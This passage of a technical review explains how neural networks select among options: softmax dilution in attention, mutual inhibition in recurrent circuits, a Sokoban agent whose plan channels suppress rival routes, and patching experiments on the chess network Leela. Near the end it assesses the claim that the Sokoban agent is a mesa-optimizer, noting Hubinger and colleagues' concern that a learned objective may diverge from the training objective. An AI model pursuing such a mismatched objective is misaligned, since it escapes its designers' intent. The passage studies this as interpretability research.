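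e^(δ/θ) / n

where θ is the temperature, a number by which the softmax divides the scores first (θ = 0.1 is the same as scale 10). The proof then shows that such a range exists for any given transformer. A language model has a finite vocabulary, and its layers are continuous functions that can only turn these finitely many inputs into vectors of limited size. The queries and keys are therefore limited in size too, and so are the scores, no matter how long the input is. For a long enough input, every weight in every head falls below any given threshold.

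How long the text must be depends on the head. Veličković and colleagues ran Google's language model Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code, where a token is a word or part of a word. The range of scores averaged 5.69 across the heads. With θ = 1, the formula implies that a head with that range can give any single token at most about 7% of its attention at the end of such a text. The widest range was 14.78, for which the formula sets no limit until the text reaches 2.6 million tokens. The theorem therefore allows some heads to select sharply over any text that people are likely to give the model.

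Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to report a feature of the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. The network was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Lowering the temperature whenever the attention was spread out, without retraining the network, raised accuracy to 57.7% with 1,024 items but only to 14.0% with 16,384.

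A temperature of zero gives all the weight to the highest score, but Veličković and colleagues argue that it would make a trained network less accurate, because the highest score sometimes belongs to the wrong item. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) treats such mistakes in ranking as a separate failure from dilution. The softmax networks he trained on a similar task had errors in their scores of a few thousandths of the range of the inputs. These errors make no difference among 16 items, but among thousands the gap between the best and the second best is often smaller than the error.

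Mohsenvand's alternative has the network compare items directly instead of giving each one a score. For every item, it counts the items ranked above it, and it picks the one with a count of zero. After training on sets of up to 16 items, the network chose correctly on at least 99.95% of sets of every size up to 16,384, in all ten training runs. The accuracy of a version trained with a soft count fell to 42% at 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand evaluated the same weights at zero temperature, accuracy was at least 99.96%, so this version had learned the right comparisons and the softmax caused the errors. Researchers who looked only at its behaviour could easily have concluded that it made no comparisons. The method needs a lot of memory and computation, since it keeps a state for every pair of items and its computation grows with the cube of the number of items.

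Mohsenvand also isolated dilution using the card game SET, where the task is to decide whether two cards on the table complete a set with the card in hand, so the options are pairs of cards. Layers trained with 8 cards on the table, or 28 pairs, reached 72.0% with 364 cards, or about 66,000 pairs. Multiplying the pairs' scores by 2, 4 and 8, with no other change, raised this to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%, so the layers had already ranked the pairs almost perfectly.

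Other remedies change the softmax itself. Scalable-Softmax, described in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), multiplies the scores by a factor proportional to log n, where n is the number of options. With a factor of 4 ln n, the option at 2.0 would get 99.0% of the weight among 100 options and 99.9% among 1,000. The same paper proposes a variant of entmax, a relative of softmax that can give low scores a weight of exactly zero, and reports that this variant does better than Scalable-Softmax on a range of tasks.

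A network can also apply the softmax to only the k highest scores. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that this avoids dilution. If k is 10, the best option in the table gets 94% of the weight, however many other options there are. But in this design, a hand-written operation does most of the comparing before the softmax runs.

### Competition in recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, so it can let options compete over time. Take two units with activities x and y, which receive the scores s₁ and s₂ as constant input. Each unit's activity decays by itself, and each inhibits the other with strength β:

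x′ = s₁ − x − βy

y′ = s₂ − y − βx

where x′ and y′ are rates of change. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the difference in activity, d = x − y:

d′ = (β − 1)d + Δs

where Δs = s₁ − s₂. Whether β is above or below 1 decides what happens.

If β is below 1, the difference between the activities settles at Δs/(1 − β). With scores of 2.0 and 1.5 and β = 0.5, the activities settle at 1.67 and 0.67. The inhibition doubles the difference from 0.5 to 1.0, but the unit with the lower score remains active.

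If β is above 1, a lead grows faster as it gets larger. With β = 2 and both units starting from zero, the difference grows exponentially and equals 0.5(eᵗ − 1) after time t. In practice activities usually cannot go below zero, and the losing unit reaches zero at about t = 1.2. The network has then selected the winner's option. The losing unit no longer inhibits the winner, whose activity settles at its own score of 2.0.

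Weak inhibition, with β below 1, can also leave only one unit active, because activities cannot fall below zero. In this network with β = 0.8, the formula for weak inhibition would put the losing unit at −0.28, so that unit stays silent. In general, when β is below 1, the weaker option goes silent if its score is less than β times the winner's.

Strong inhibition makes the outcome depend on the starting point. With β = 2, the second unit wins despite its lower score if it starts more than 0.5 ahead. Such a network may therefore keep an earlier choice after the scores change.

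When more than two units all inhibit one another, the difference between any two active units follows the same equation, so adding units doesn't shrink the leading unit's advantage the way it does in a softmax. One of the best-studied examples in a trained network is a Sokoban agent in which competing plans inhibit each other through convolutional kernels (small grids of weights).

*On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All* (Maass, 2000) studies winner-take-all as a basic operation that outputs 1 for the largest of n inputs and 0 for the others. The number of threshold gates, which output only 0 or 1, needed to build it grows with the square of n, but Maass points out that an analogue electronic circuit can do it with about 2n transistors. He also shows that a circuit can approximate any continuous function with a single soft winner-take-all gate, which gives graded outputs, as its only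 nonlinear part. Competition between units is therefore useful for much more than choosing between options, so finding it in a network doesn't show that the competing quantities are option scores.

### Accumulators and attractors

Psychologists and neuroscientists developed models of competition to explain decisions that take time. Usher and McClelland (2001), in *The time course of perceptual choice*, proposed the leaky competing accumulator. Each alternative has a unit that collects noisy evidence in its favour, loses some of what it has collected, and inhibits the other units. If k is the rate of loss, the difference between two units obeys

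d′ = (β − k)d + Δs + noise

This is the earlier equation, except that the decay rate can now vary. If β equals k, the two effects cancel, and the difference is the running total of the evidence. The model then behaves like the diffusion model, an older account of such decisions in which a single total drifts towards one of two limits. If k is larger, recent evidence counts more because early evidence fades. If β is larger, a small early lead grows, so early evidence has the most influence. Usher and McClelland also introduced a task that can distinguish these cases by controlling when the evidence for each choice arrives.

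In *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits*, Wang (2002) built a more realistic model from simulated spiking neurons. It reproduces experiments in which monkeys watch a cloud of moving dots and indicate with an eye movement which way most of them are going. A separate population of neurons represents each direction. The review *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* explains that both populations excite a common pool of inhibitory neurons, which suppresses them both, whereas the populations in Usher and McClelland's model inhibit each other directly. The neurons within each population also excite one another.

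A simplified version shows why this also produces a winner. Let each population excite itself with strength w, and let the shared pool inhibit both with strength c times their total activity:

x′ = s₁ − x + wx − c(x + y)

y′ = s₂ − y + wy − c(x + y)

When we subtract, the inhibition drops out, because it is the same for both:

d′ = (w − 1)d + Δs

In this version the runaway comes from self-excitation, while the inhibition only keeps the total activity from growing without limit. That fits a result in *Reproducing a decision-making network in a virtual visual discrimination task*, which reimplements Wang's model. When the investigators weakened the excitation within each population from 1.7 to 1.4, the model could no longer make a choice between weak stimuli, and both populations stayed equally active. It also stopped remembering its choice after the stimulus ended. (These strengths are on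 the model's own scale, so they cannot be compared with the threshold of w = 1.)

A working version of the model settles into one of its attractors, which are patterns of activity that sustain themselves. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* describes a later model of the same type, in which the activity of both populations first rises together. Then one keeps rising while the other falls, and this split happens more slowly when the motion is weak. When the model makes an error, the winning population is less active and the losing one more active than on correct trials, so the activity still reflects how close the decision was.

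### Traces in weights and activations

If a network used a tournament, its feedforward layers would contain units that weight two scores with opposite signs. Such a unit is zero when one option is ahead, and otherwise its activation equals the other option's lead. A losing score has no effect beyond the round in which it loses. In the chess puzzle, raising the rook move's score from 1 to 2.5 would change nothing after that round, while raising it to 3.5 would raise the maximum by 0.5. In a shallow network like Myrisiotis's, changing a losing score can change many units in the second layer, with the effects cancelling at the output. An investigator who ablated these units one at a time would find that many of them matter, but might never recognise that the network is comparing scores.

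If an attention head selects the option, one strong pattern that follows the option scores should account for most of the query-key matrix, and the value vectors should copy whatever identifies an option. The scores of the rejected options should be readable before the softmax and should rank the second-best option above the third. If the head were instead only looking up a winner that an earlier layer had already marked, the rejected options would probably all get similar low scores, however good they were.

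Two interventions can confirm that a head selects by attention. Swapping the value vectors of two options should make the head pass on the wrong option's content without changing the attention weights. Adding copies of the second-best option should lower the winner's attention weight by the amount the softmax formula predicts, whereas the copies would not affect a tournament.

Competition in a recurrent network should appear as negative weights between the units for different options, or as positive weights among the units for each option plus inhibition shared across options. A search for direct inhibition would miss the second arrangement. The activations should separate gradually, taking longer when the scores are close, and the effect of an intervention should depend on its timing. In the example with β = 2, a push of just over 0.5 at the start makes the weaker option win, but after one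 unit of time the push must exceed 1.36.

Timing also affects the first of the four tests, which decodes the scores of rejected options. Strong competition silences the losing options' units, so a probe that reads them afterwards will find no scores, even though the network compared every option. The probe has to read the activations while the options are still competing, or find the inputs that drove the competition.

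## A Sokoban agent in which competing plans suppress each other

Training can produce the mutual inhibition described in the previous section without anyone designing it. The best-documented case is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the network's choice between two routes to particular weights. A revised version was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026). Gross and colleagues explained their small transformers more completely, but those networks only had to find the largest of four integers, while the Sokoban network has to work out its options before choosing between them.

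### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels in these experiments are 10 by 10 squares, with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, gains 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 on every step.

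The network is a DRC(3,3), or Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose activations form grids laid out like the board. Each layer has 32 of these grids, called channels. To update a square, the layer applies its kernels to the 3 × 3 patch around it, with the same weights at every square. The network has three such layers and runs through them three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Output layers then give a probability for each of the four moves and one value estimate. The network has 1.29 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the language model GPT-2 small.

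The network learned by trial and error over 2 billion steps, without a search program like the one that produces AlphaZero's training targets. So if it compares routes, that can't be because it was trained to reproduce a search program's results.

The agent solves 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels that it did not see in training, and 81.3% if the experimenters first show it the starting position six extra times without carrying out its moves. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a post by the research organisation FAR AI, describes a level in which the agent paces around at the start, but takes a more direct path if it gets extra time first. The extra time evidently helps the network work out a plan, but it would also help a network that slowly developed a single plan, so these results don't show that the agent compares several.

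### Path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and found 59 that represent future moves, which they call path channels. In a box-down channel, a high activation on a square means a box on that square will go down. A route is a chain of such squares, so high box-right activations along a row, followed by high box-down activations along a column, represent a route right and then down. Twenty of the path channels represent pushes, ten represent the player's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark objects such as targets, eight extract the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

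The network has several channels for each direction, partly because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels the 40 after that. If one box has to move right across a square and another has to move down across it later, a long-term channel stores the downward push until the first box has passed, and then a short-term channel takes over.

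To push a box down, the player has to stand on the square above it, so some kernels in the network copy the box-down activations one square up, into a channel for the player's steps. Other channels pick out the step at the player's current square and pass it to the output layers.

The channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead. Given one square where a certain push will happen and one where it won't, the channels have a higher activation at the first in more than 95% of cases. To test whether the network relies on what the channels store, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped their memory at every step without disabling them. They replaced the activations with those the network would compute from the previous observation alone, starting from a blank state. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't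 explain this difference, because wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

They also edited the channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent take a different move. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels, and in 53.2% with the channels for the player's steps, which only matter when the player is not pushing a box. The 86.3% figure is generous because an attempt counted as a success if the agent could be made to take any one of the alternative moves. An earlier study of the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), used probes to steer the boxes. It succeeded with at least one alternative direction in 82.5% of cases, but the average over all directions was 49.3%. Many failures were pushes that would have left a box stuck, so some other information in the network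 seems to override the edited plan.

### How routes grow and die back

When a level starts, the network marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes and the targets. Kernels then extend these routes one square per convolution, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Strong kernels continue a route in a straight line, and weaker ones add turns. A route that runs into a wall picks up a negative activation there. The kernels that extend routes also carry this negative activation back along the squares they just filled, which erases the failed stretch.

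Taufeeque and colleagues show this on a 20 by 20 level. The plan extends backwards from the target and reaches a junction where it can continue straight or turn. The straight continuation gets the higher activation because the straight kernels have larger weights, and it suppresses the turn. The straight continuation then turns at one wall and runs into another. The negative activation from the second wall spreads back to the junction and weakens the straight continuation there. The turn, which had been suppressed, becomes active and leads to the box.

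The turn became active because the competing direction weakened, not because of new information in the turn's favour. Nothing equivalent happens in the direct network from the opening chess example, because it never represents the alternatives to its move. A network that followed one plan and repaired it when it failed could look similar from outside, so distinguishing the two kinds of network requires examining how the directions affect each other.

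### Two equally good routes

In another level, a box can reach its target by going down and then right or by going right and then down. By the second tick of the first step, both routes are visible in the activations, and the down and right channels are about equally active on the box's square. The network then extends both routes. Four ticks later, the down channel dominates on the box's square, and the route that starts to the right disappears.

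The kernels that connect the short-term box channels cause this. By the end of training, the weights from a direction's channels to themselves average about 0.5, and the weights to the channels of the other directions on the same square average about −0.2.

A simplified calculation shows what such weights do. Suppose the down and right activations start at 1.0 and 0.9, and each tick applies only these two weights. After one tick, down is 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.32, and right is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.25. Both numbers shrink because the calculation leaves out the other inputs that keep routes active. But the ratio of down to right grows from 1.1 at the start to 1.3, 1.8 and 5.0 after the first three ticks, and right becomes negative after the fourth. Without the negative weights, the ratio would stay at 1.1.

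The real network also uses a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each layer multiplies a candidate activation by a gate, which is the sigmoid of a weighted sum that includes the rival directions. If the candidate is 0.8 and the sum is 2, the gate is 0.88 and the channel receives 0.70. If inhibition lowers the sum to −4, the gate is 0.02 and the channel receives almost nothing. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the subtraction followed by the sigmoid as an approximate argmax.

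When they set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that these kernels select one route, although it comes from a single level that they built for the test. A useful further test would be to count how many ordinary levels the agent still solves without these kernels.

Since the routes in this level are equally good, it cannot show that the better one wins. The down channels have larger positive weights to themselves than the right channels do, and this built-in bias breaks the tie. The experiment therefore shows how one option eliminates another when the scores that would normally decide between them are almost equal.

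Only the short-term channels compete in this way. If the long-term channels did too, a plan to push one box across a square could erase a plan to push another box across it later in a different direction. Two directions active on the same square are therefore not necessarily alternatives.

### Other training runs

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same weights in four more networks trained from different random starting points. An automatic method found between 21 and 28 box channels in each. The method makes errors, and its F1 score, which combines missed channels and false finds, was 73.7% for box and player channels. Most of the networks had the expected pattern of positive weights within a direction and negative or weaker ones between directions, so the pattern is not an accident of one training run. However, they compared only the weights and did not test whether removing them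 leaves rival routes active in the other networks.

They also tracked when the pattern appears in training, using the index

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where self is the average weight within a direction and cross is the average weight between directions. The index jumped from −1 to 1 at around 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. This looks like a sudden change, but the index equals exactly 1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however small they are. The jump shows when the signs were in place. The weights themselves continued to grow long afterwards.

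### Do the activations work like a Q function?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels contain something like the outputs of a deep Q-network, an estimate for each square and direction of how good it would be to push a box that way.

A push's activation carries information about its consequences. Targets produce positive activation and obstacles produce negative activation, and the kernels spread both along the routes. A wall several squares away can therefore lower a push's activation, much as a Q-value is lower when an action leads to a bad outcome later. When two directions compete, the network generally keeps the one with the higher activation.

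But the activations leave out part of the reward. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step, so a Q function should give a longer route a lower value. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of this in the path channels. The agent usually takes short routes anyway because the kernels extend every route at about the same speed. A short route therefore connects the box to the target first and suppresses the others before they are complete.

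They tested this explanation by making the agent choose the longer of two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The six extra pushes lose 0.6 points, so an accurate Q function should normally favour the shorter route. The experimenters set the network's starting activations so that both routes were already in place except for the last two squares. Both then reached the target, but the longer one had a higher activation there because the strong straight-line kernels boosted it more. The network kept it and erased the shorter one. In a second version, the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, and the network chose the shorter route.

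The two versions differ by a single square but had opposite outcomes. This fits a race in which the first route to connect wins, without any comparison of quality. But a race doesn't explain the first version, where both routes arrived and the one with the higher activation won. The network seems to combine the two mechanisms, so that a route with a head start can suppress the other, and if neither has a head start, the one with the higher activation wins. In this level, the activations reflected how much of the remaining path was straight, which has little to do with reward. The experiment used one level and activations that the experimenters had planted, so it doesn't show how often the agent takes a longer route in normal play.

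The network's value head has to predict the total penalty for the remaining steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it probably does so by counting the active squares in the path channels. If all four boxes are off their targets and the agent needs 30 more steps, it can expect 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points, ignoring any discount on later rewards. A longer plan has more active squares, so a count would give a reasonable estimate of the 3 points lost to steps. The researchers did not test this suggestion. If it is right, activating extra squares away from any route should lower the value estimate.

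It would also mean that the network takes plan length into account too late to affect the choice. The plans would compete through activations that don't depend on length, and the value head would then estimate the value of the winning plan. A correct value estimate would therefore be poor evidence that the network had compared the values of the alternatives.

### Plans that turn out to be infeasible

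In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied how the plans of a separately trained DRC(3,3) change over time. They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Joining up the predictions gives a picture of the plan at each tick.

In one of Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent at first plans to push a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. This would fail because the box would block the corridor and keep the player from reaching another box behind it. Over the following ticks, the plan changes to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, the agent plans for the first three ticks to push two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes can reach only that target, and by the fifth tick the agent plans to push the other box elsewhere.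 When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the plan changed to go around it.

The corridor was open, so these changes suggest that the activations depend on more than whether walls block a path. They are evidence that the network reacts to at least some consequences of a plan. Bush and colleagues present them as qualitative evidence, with five handmade levels for each kind of revision. They also gave the agent 15 extra ticks before its first move and found that, on average over 1,000 episodes, the decoded plans matched its later behaviour increasingly well over those ticks.

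Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. A network could do this one plan at a time, without ever holding two at once. Their method also makes it hard to detect competing plans. The pictures show only one prediction per square, and the probes were trained on the pushes the agent made, which didn't teach them to detect alternatives that lost. Reading the path channels directly avoids this problem.

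### The four tests

The network passes the first test, at least in the levels built to show it. The losing direction has its own activation, which an investigator can read directly from a channel, without a probe that might compute the answer itself. The channels also reflect future moves, beyond what is visible on the board. A linear model predicted the activations of the box channels with an average correlation of 66% from the visible objects and future moves together, but only 21% from the visible objects alone. An investigator has to read the losing direction's activation early, because the competition suppresses it within a few ticks.

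The second test is whether the scores track quality, and the evidence is mixed. The activations track whether a route is blocked but not how long it is. Bush and colleagues' examples suggest that the activations also reflect some less obvious problems. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes which plan wins, regardless of which plan is best. Levels that the agent fails would help show what the activations track. If the activations favoured a workable route early on and the network still followed another, they would be tracking something other than which route the agent was leaning towards.

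The third test is to raise only the rejected option's score, but the main steering experiment by Bush and colleagues also lowers the favourite's score. They made 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which a box could be pushed to its target by a short or a long path. In the network's activations, they weakened the short path and strengthened the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long path under this intervention and under the same intervention with random directions.

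| Layer edited | Player takes the long path | Random control | Box takes the long route | Random control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan clearly affects what the agent does, but weakening the short path might have been enough by itself.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how failed routes disappear. They made the negative activations at walls positive, which raises the score of a route that the network would otherwise reject. In the 20 by 20 level, the network then kept a plan that went through a wall. Across 512 levels, the same change prevented the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that the second figure is lower because short-term channels also go negative when they lose a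 competition or when a push would leave a box stuck. The 512-level test measured whether the plan persisted, not which move the agent made. A more direct experiment would raise the losing plan's activation in small steps, which could show whether the agent's choice changes when that activation exceeds the favourite's.

On the fourth test, this is stronger evidence than the output layers of AlphaZero or a deep Q-network provide. Training produced the kernels that connect the directions, these kernels take the activations of several options as input, and removing them left both options active. However, they compare directions on a single square, and the network handles each box separately. Nobody has found a component that selects between two complete solutions to a level.

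### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it is itself an optimizer with an explicit objective. They worried that this objective might differ from the training objective. In 2024, the version of *Pacing Outside the Box* on the forum LessWrong presented the Sokoban network as the first clear-cut example of a mesa-optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues repeat the claim in their later paper, citing the planning process and value function they found. They add that the value function leaves out the training reward's penalty for each step, a difference they consider harmless.

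In their own earlier paper, from 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that this network does not search. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They had found no plans that were active at the same time and no mechanism for comparing them, and a probe for the value of each plan had failed. The two-route level provides an example of both simultaneous plans and a mechanism for comparing them, since partial plans count under this definition. The failed probe is still an objection, because no one has since found a single number for the value of a whole plan. In the later account, that value is spread over the squares of a route and emerges as their activations settle.

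The claim also depends on what counts as an objective. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque and colleagues define search or optimization as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The Sokoban network arguably fits this definition if "best" can mean unblocked and quick to connect. Hubinger and colleagues require an explicit objective, which is a harder condition to meet. The preference for short routes, for instance, exists only in the speed at which kernels extend them, so the network has no representation of length that could be identified as part of the goal. The slides are more cautious than the paper and list "sort of a value function" among the findings. The paper's 2025 title refers to a value function, but the abstract of the conference version doesn't mention one and calls the algorithm "planning-like".

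The process also works on levels unlike those in training, which supports the claim. Bush and colleagues' agent formed sensible plans for levels with five or six boxes, and it connected boxes to targets even in levels without a player, where no plan could be carried out. One would expect this from a general procedure for joining boxes to targets, and it would be hard to explain with a list of memorised responses.

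But joining boxes to targets is the only goal that the procedure has been shown to pursue. An earlier FAR AI network, described in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, has the same limitation. It solves a maze by filling in dead ends until only the path between two points is left. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too narrow to be much use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network is a better example of learned search, in the weaker sense used here, because it solves a much harder problem and has a mechanism for choosing between competing routes. It tells us less about whether a network can represent a goal separately from the procedure that pursues it, and Hubinger and colleagues' concern about mismatched objectives depends on that part of the definition.

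## Interventions on future moves in a chess network

The Sokoban network represents its plans in channels laid out like the board, so researchers could watch it choose between two routes. Leela also has separate activations for each square, but its plans are harder to read from them. Researchers have mostly studied Leela by changing its activations and measuring the effect on its move probabilities.

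### One token per square

The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million parameters. It processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a word, with a separate vector of 768 activations for each square. Attention heads can move information between any two squares. Leela's developers added a component called smolgen, which takes the whole board as input and adds to the attention scores before the softmax. Multiplying out the query and key weights, as Gross and colleagues did for their small transformers, would therefore give only part of each score.

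The policy head computes two vectors from each square's final activations: a(s) for moves that start on square s, and b(t) for moves that end on square t. The logit of a move is their product:

z(s→t) = a(s) · b(t)

The logit for moving the rook from d4 to h4 is a(d4) · b(h4), which depends only on the final activations at those two squares. The policy head then excludes illegal moves and applies a softmax.

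The policy head computes each logit without using the others, so any learned comparison between moves must happen earlier, in the 15 layers. If the strength of one move affects another move's logit, that effect must already be present in the layers' output at the squares involved. Two moves by the same piece also share the vector a(s), so changing this vector can change both logits.

### Patching the third move

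Jenner and colleagues wanted puzzles that Leela could not solve by shallow rules of thumb. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept about 22,500. In these, Leela assigned each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, while a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters assigned each of them at most 10%. The weaker network also had to assign the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was predictable.

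For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred corrupted boards by adding or removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They kept only corruptions that cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% but lowered the weaker network's log-odds by no more than 0.2. They also discarded changes that clearly improved the player's position, since these often just create a better move. From the rest, they picked the one that changed the weaker network's probabilities least.

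They then patched one square at a time. In the knight puzzle, the third move, counting both sides' moves, is rook to h4. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds by an average of 1.88, as mentioned earlier. Among the 61 squares other than the corrupted one and the targets of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one with which the first move's target square attends to the third move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and did more damage than setting the other 4,095 to zero. The head therefore seems to carry information about a future move back to the square where the present move lands. It does this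 mainly when the opponent captures on that square, as the pawn does on g6. Such puzzles make up 83% of the set. In the rest, setting the other 4,095 weights to zero did more damage.

Other heads attend along the legal moves of one type of piece. When the third move was by that type of piece, Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from reading the move's target square, but left the link to the square the piece came from. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, so the network seems to work out what the piece would do once it arrived. Together with the probe for the third move's square, described earlier, this is good evidence that Leela uses future moves.

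All of these puzzles have one winning line, which Leela finds. Jenner and colleagues list as a limitation that they "do not test whether Leela compares multiple different lines of play". In his post, Jenner writes that he strongly suspects it sometimes does, but that the group's anecdotal evidence was harder to turn into systematic experiments.

### Two good lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studies the same network and mostly extends the earlier experiments to longer sequences of moves. Patching the square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle, and patching the square of the seventh had a small effect. Another experiment addresses the question that Jenner and colleagues left open.

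Cruz needed puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 0.3. After either move, Leela had to give the expected reply a probability of at least 0.7, and then the player's next move at least 0.7. One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's solution, and the solution could not be a checkmate, because Leela seems to handle checkmates differently. The player's moves, which are the first and third in each line, also had to land on four different squares, labeled 1A, 3A, 1B and 3B. Out of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the conditions. The corrupted boards had to make both A and B much less attractive while leaving both legal.

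Patching 1B consistently raised the log-odds of A, and patching 1A raised those of B. This is expected, since the activations on 1B enter B's logit directly. More interestingly, patching the third move 3B often raised the log-odds of A, and patching 3A often raised those of B. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line. They varied across the four types of puzzle in Cruz's plots (36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles) and were strongest in the types that rely heavily on L12H12.

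Cruz also set individual attention weights in L12H12 to zero. The head carried information from 3A to 1A and from 3B to 1B, with little passing between the two lines.

This separation did not hold in some puzzles that Cruz composed by hand, in which two different first moves each force checkmate on the player's next move. There, L12H12 also connected the third-move square of one line with the first-move square of the other. Comparing the two lines would require some connection like this, but the head may only be matching squares where a piece could give checkmate with squares where a sacrifice lands, which would produce four pairs when there are two of each. These positions may also be too unusual to be informative, because Cruz found no puzzles of this kind in the Lichess collection, and Leela doesn't always play one of the checkmates even in simple examples.

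The main experiment suggests that Leela considers B's future when it scores B. The corrupted boards made both moves worse, yet patching a square from one line often helped the other line's move, so the network seems to store information about each line on that line's own squares. Under Jenner's alternative, in which a network examines one promising line and otherwise plays a "safe" move, the future of the safe move should not matter.

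The averages could also come from a network that examines only one line per puzzle. If it examined A in some puzzles and B in others, both third-move squares would matter on average. Ruling this out would require showing that patching 3A lowers A's logit and patching 3B lowers B's logit in the same puzzle.

### What the softmax explains

Even if Leela scores both lines, it might not compare them before the output. Cruz measures changes in log-odds, which rise for one move whenever a rival's logit falls. If A and B each have 45% and patching 3B lowers only B's logit, by 1, A's log-odds rise by 0.73. The pattern Cruz reports is therefore what one would expect if the network scored the two lines independently and compared them only in the output softmax.

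The control with an unrelated third move, C, would rule it out. In Leela, C should involve a different piece and a different target square from both A and B, because the policy head computes a move's logit from the piece's starting square and the target square. Cruz's conditions also allow A and B to be moves by the same piece. Those puzzles would need separate treatment, because a patch that disturbs the information on that piece's square could change A's logit directly.

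A quicker check would use only the log-odds of the two moves. If B's logit falls and no other logit changes, A's log-odds always rise by less than B's log-odds fall. In the example, A's rise by 0.73 and B's fall by 1. If A's rose by more than B's fell, other logits must have changed too, though the check wouldn't show why.

We have some reason to expect an interaction, because Leela's training targets contain one. In the earlier example of AlphaZero's search, lowering the knight move's value also raised the ratio of rook-move visits to king-move visits from about 20 to about 28. A network that reproduced such targets exactly would have to adjust the ratio between two moves when a third gets weaker. Leela may only approximate this adjustment, or may have learned patterns that happen to produce it.

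### Editing individual features

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied a later Leela network called BT4. The researchers trained new layers that imitate BT4's own but break their computations into features, most of which are inactive on any given square. Many features have a clear meaning, such as "this square holds one of the player's pawns". In the knight puzzle, the researchers found rook-attack features active on h4 that feed into the target square g6, which supports the account by Jenner and colleagues.

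In one position that Lin and colleagues tested, queen takes h7 is checkmate, but BT4 gives a slightly higher probability to a pawn capture on g7. Lin and colleagues switched off the feature that marks White's pawn on g2. They also ran BT4 on the same position without that pawn. The table gives each move's logit, with its probability in brackets.

| Move | Original position | Feature switched off | Pawn removed |
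| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 2.04 (28.8%) | 3.53 (90.6%) | 3.59 (91.7%) |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 (35.8%) | −0.79 (1.20%) | −2.29 (0.26%) |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 (26.1%) | −2.24 (0.28%) | −1.42 (0.61%) |

The table includes logits, so it allows the check that the two-line experiment lacks. All the other moves together had 9.3% of the probability before the edit and 7.9% after it. The checkmate's probability rose from 3.1 to 11.4 times their total, a gain of about 1.3 in logit relative to those moves. The softmax alone cannot change this ratio, so the edit must have strengthened the checkmate inside the network.

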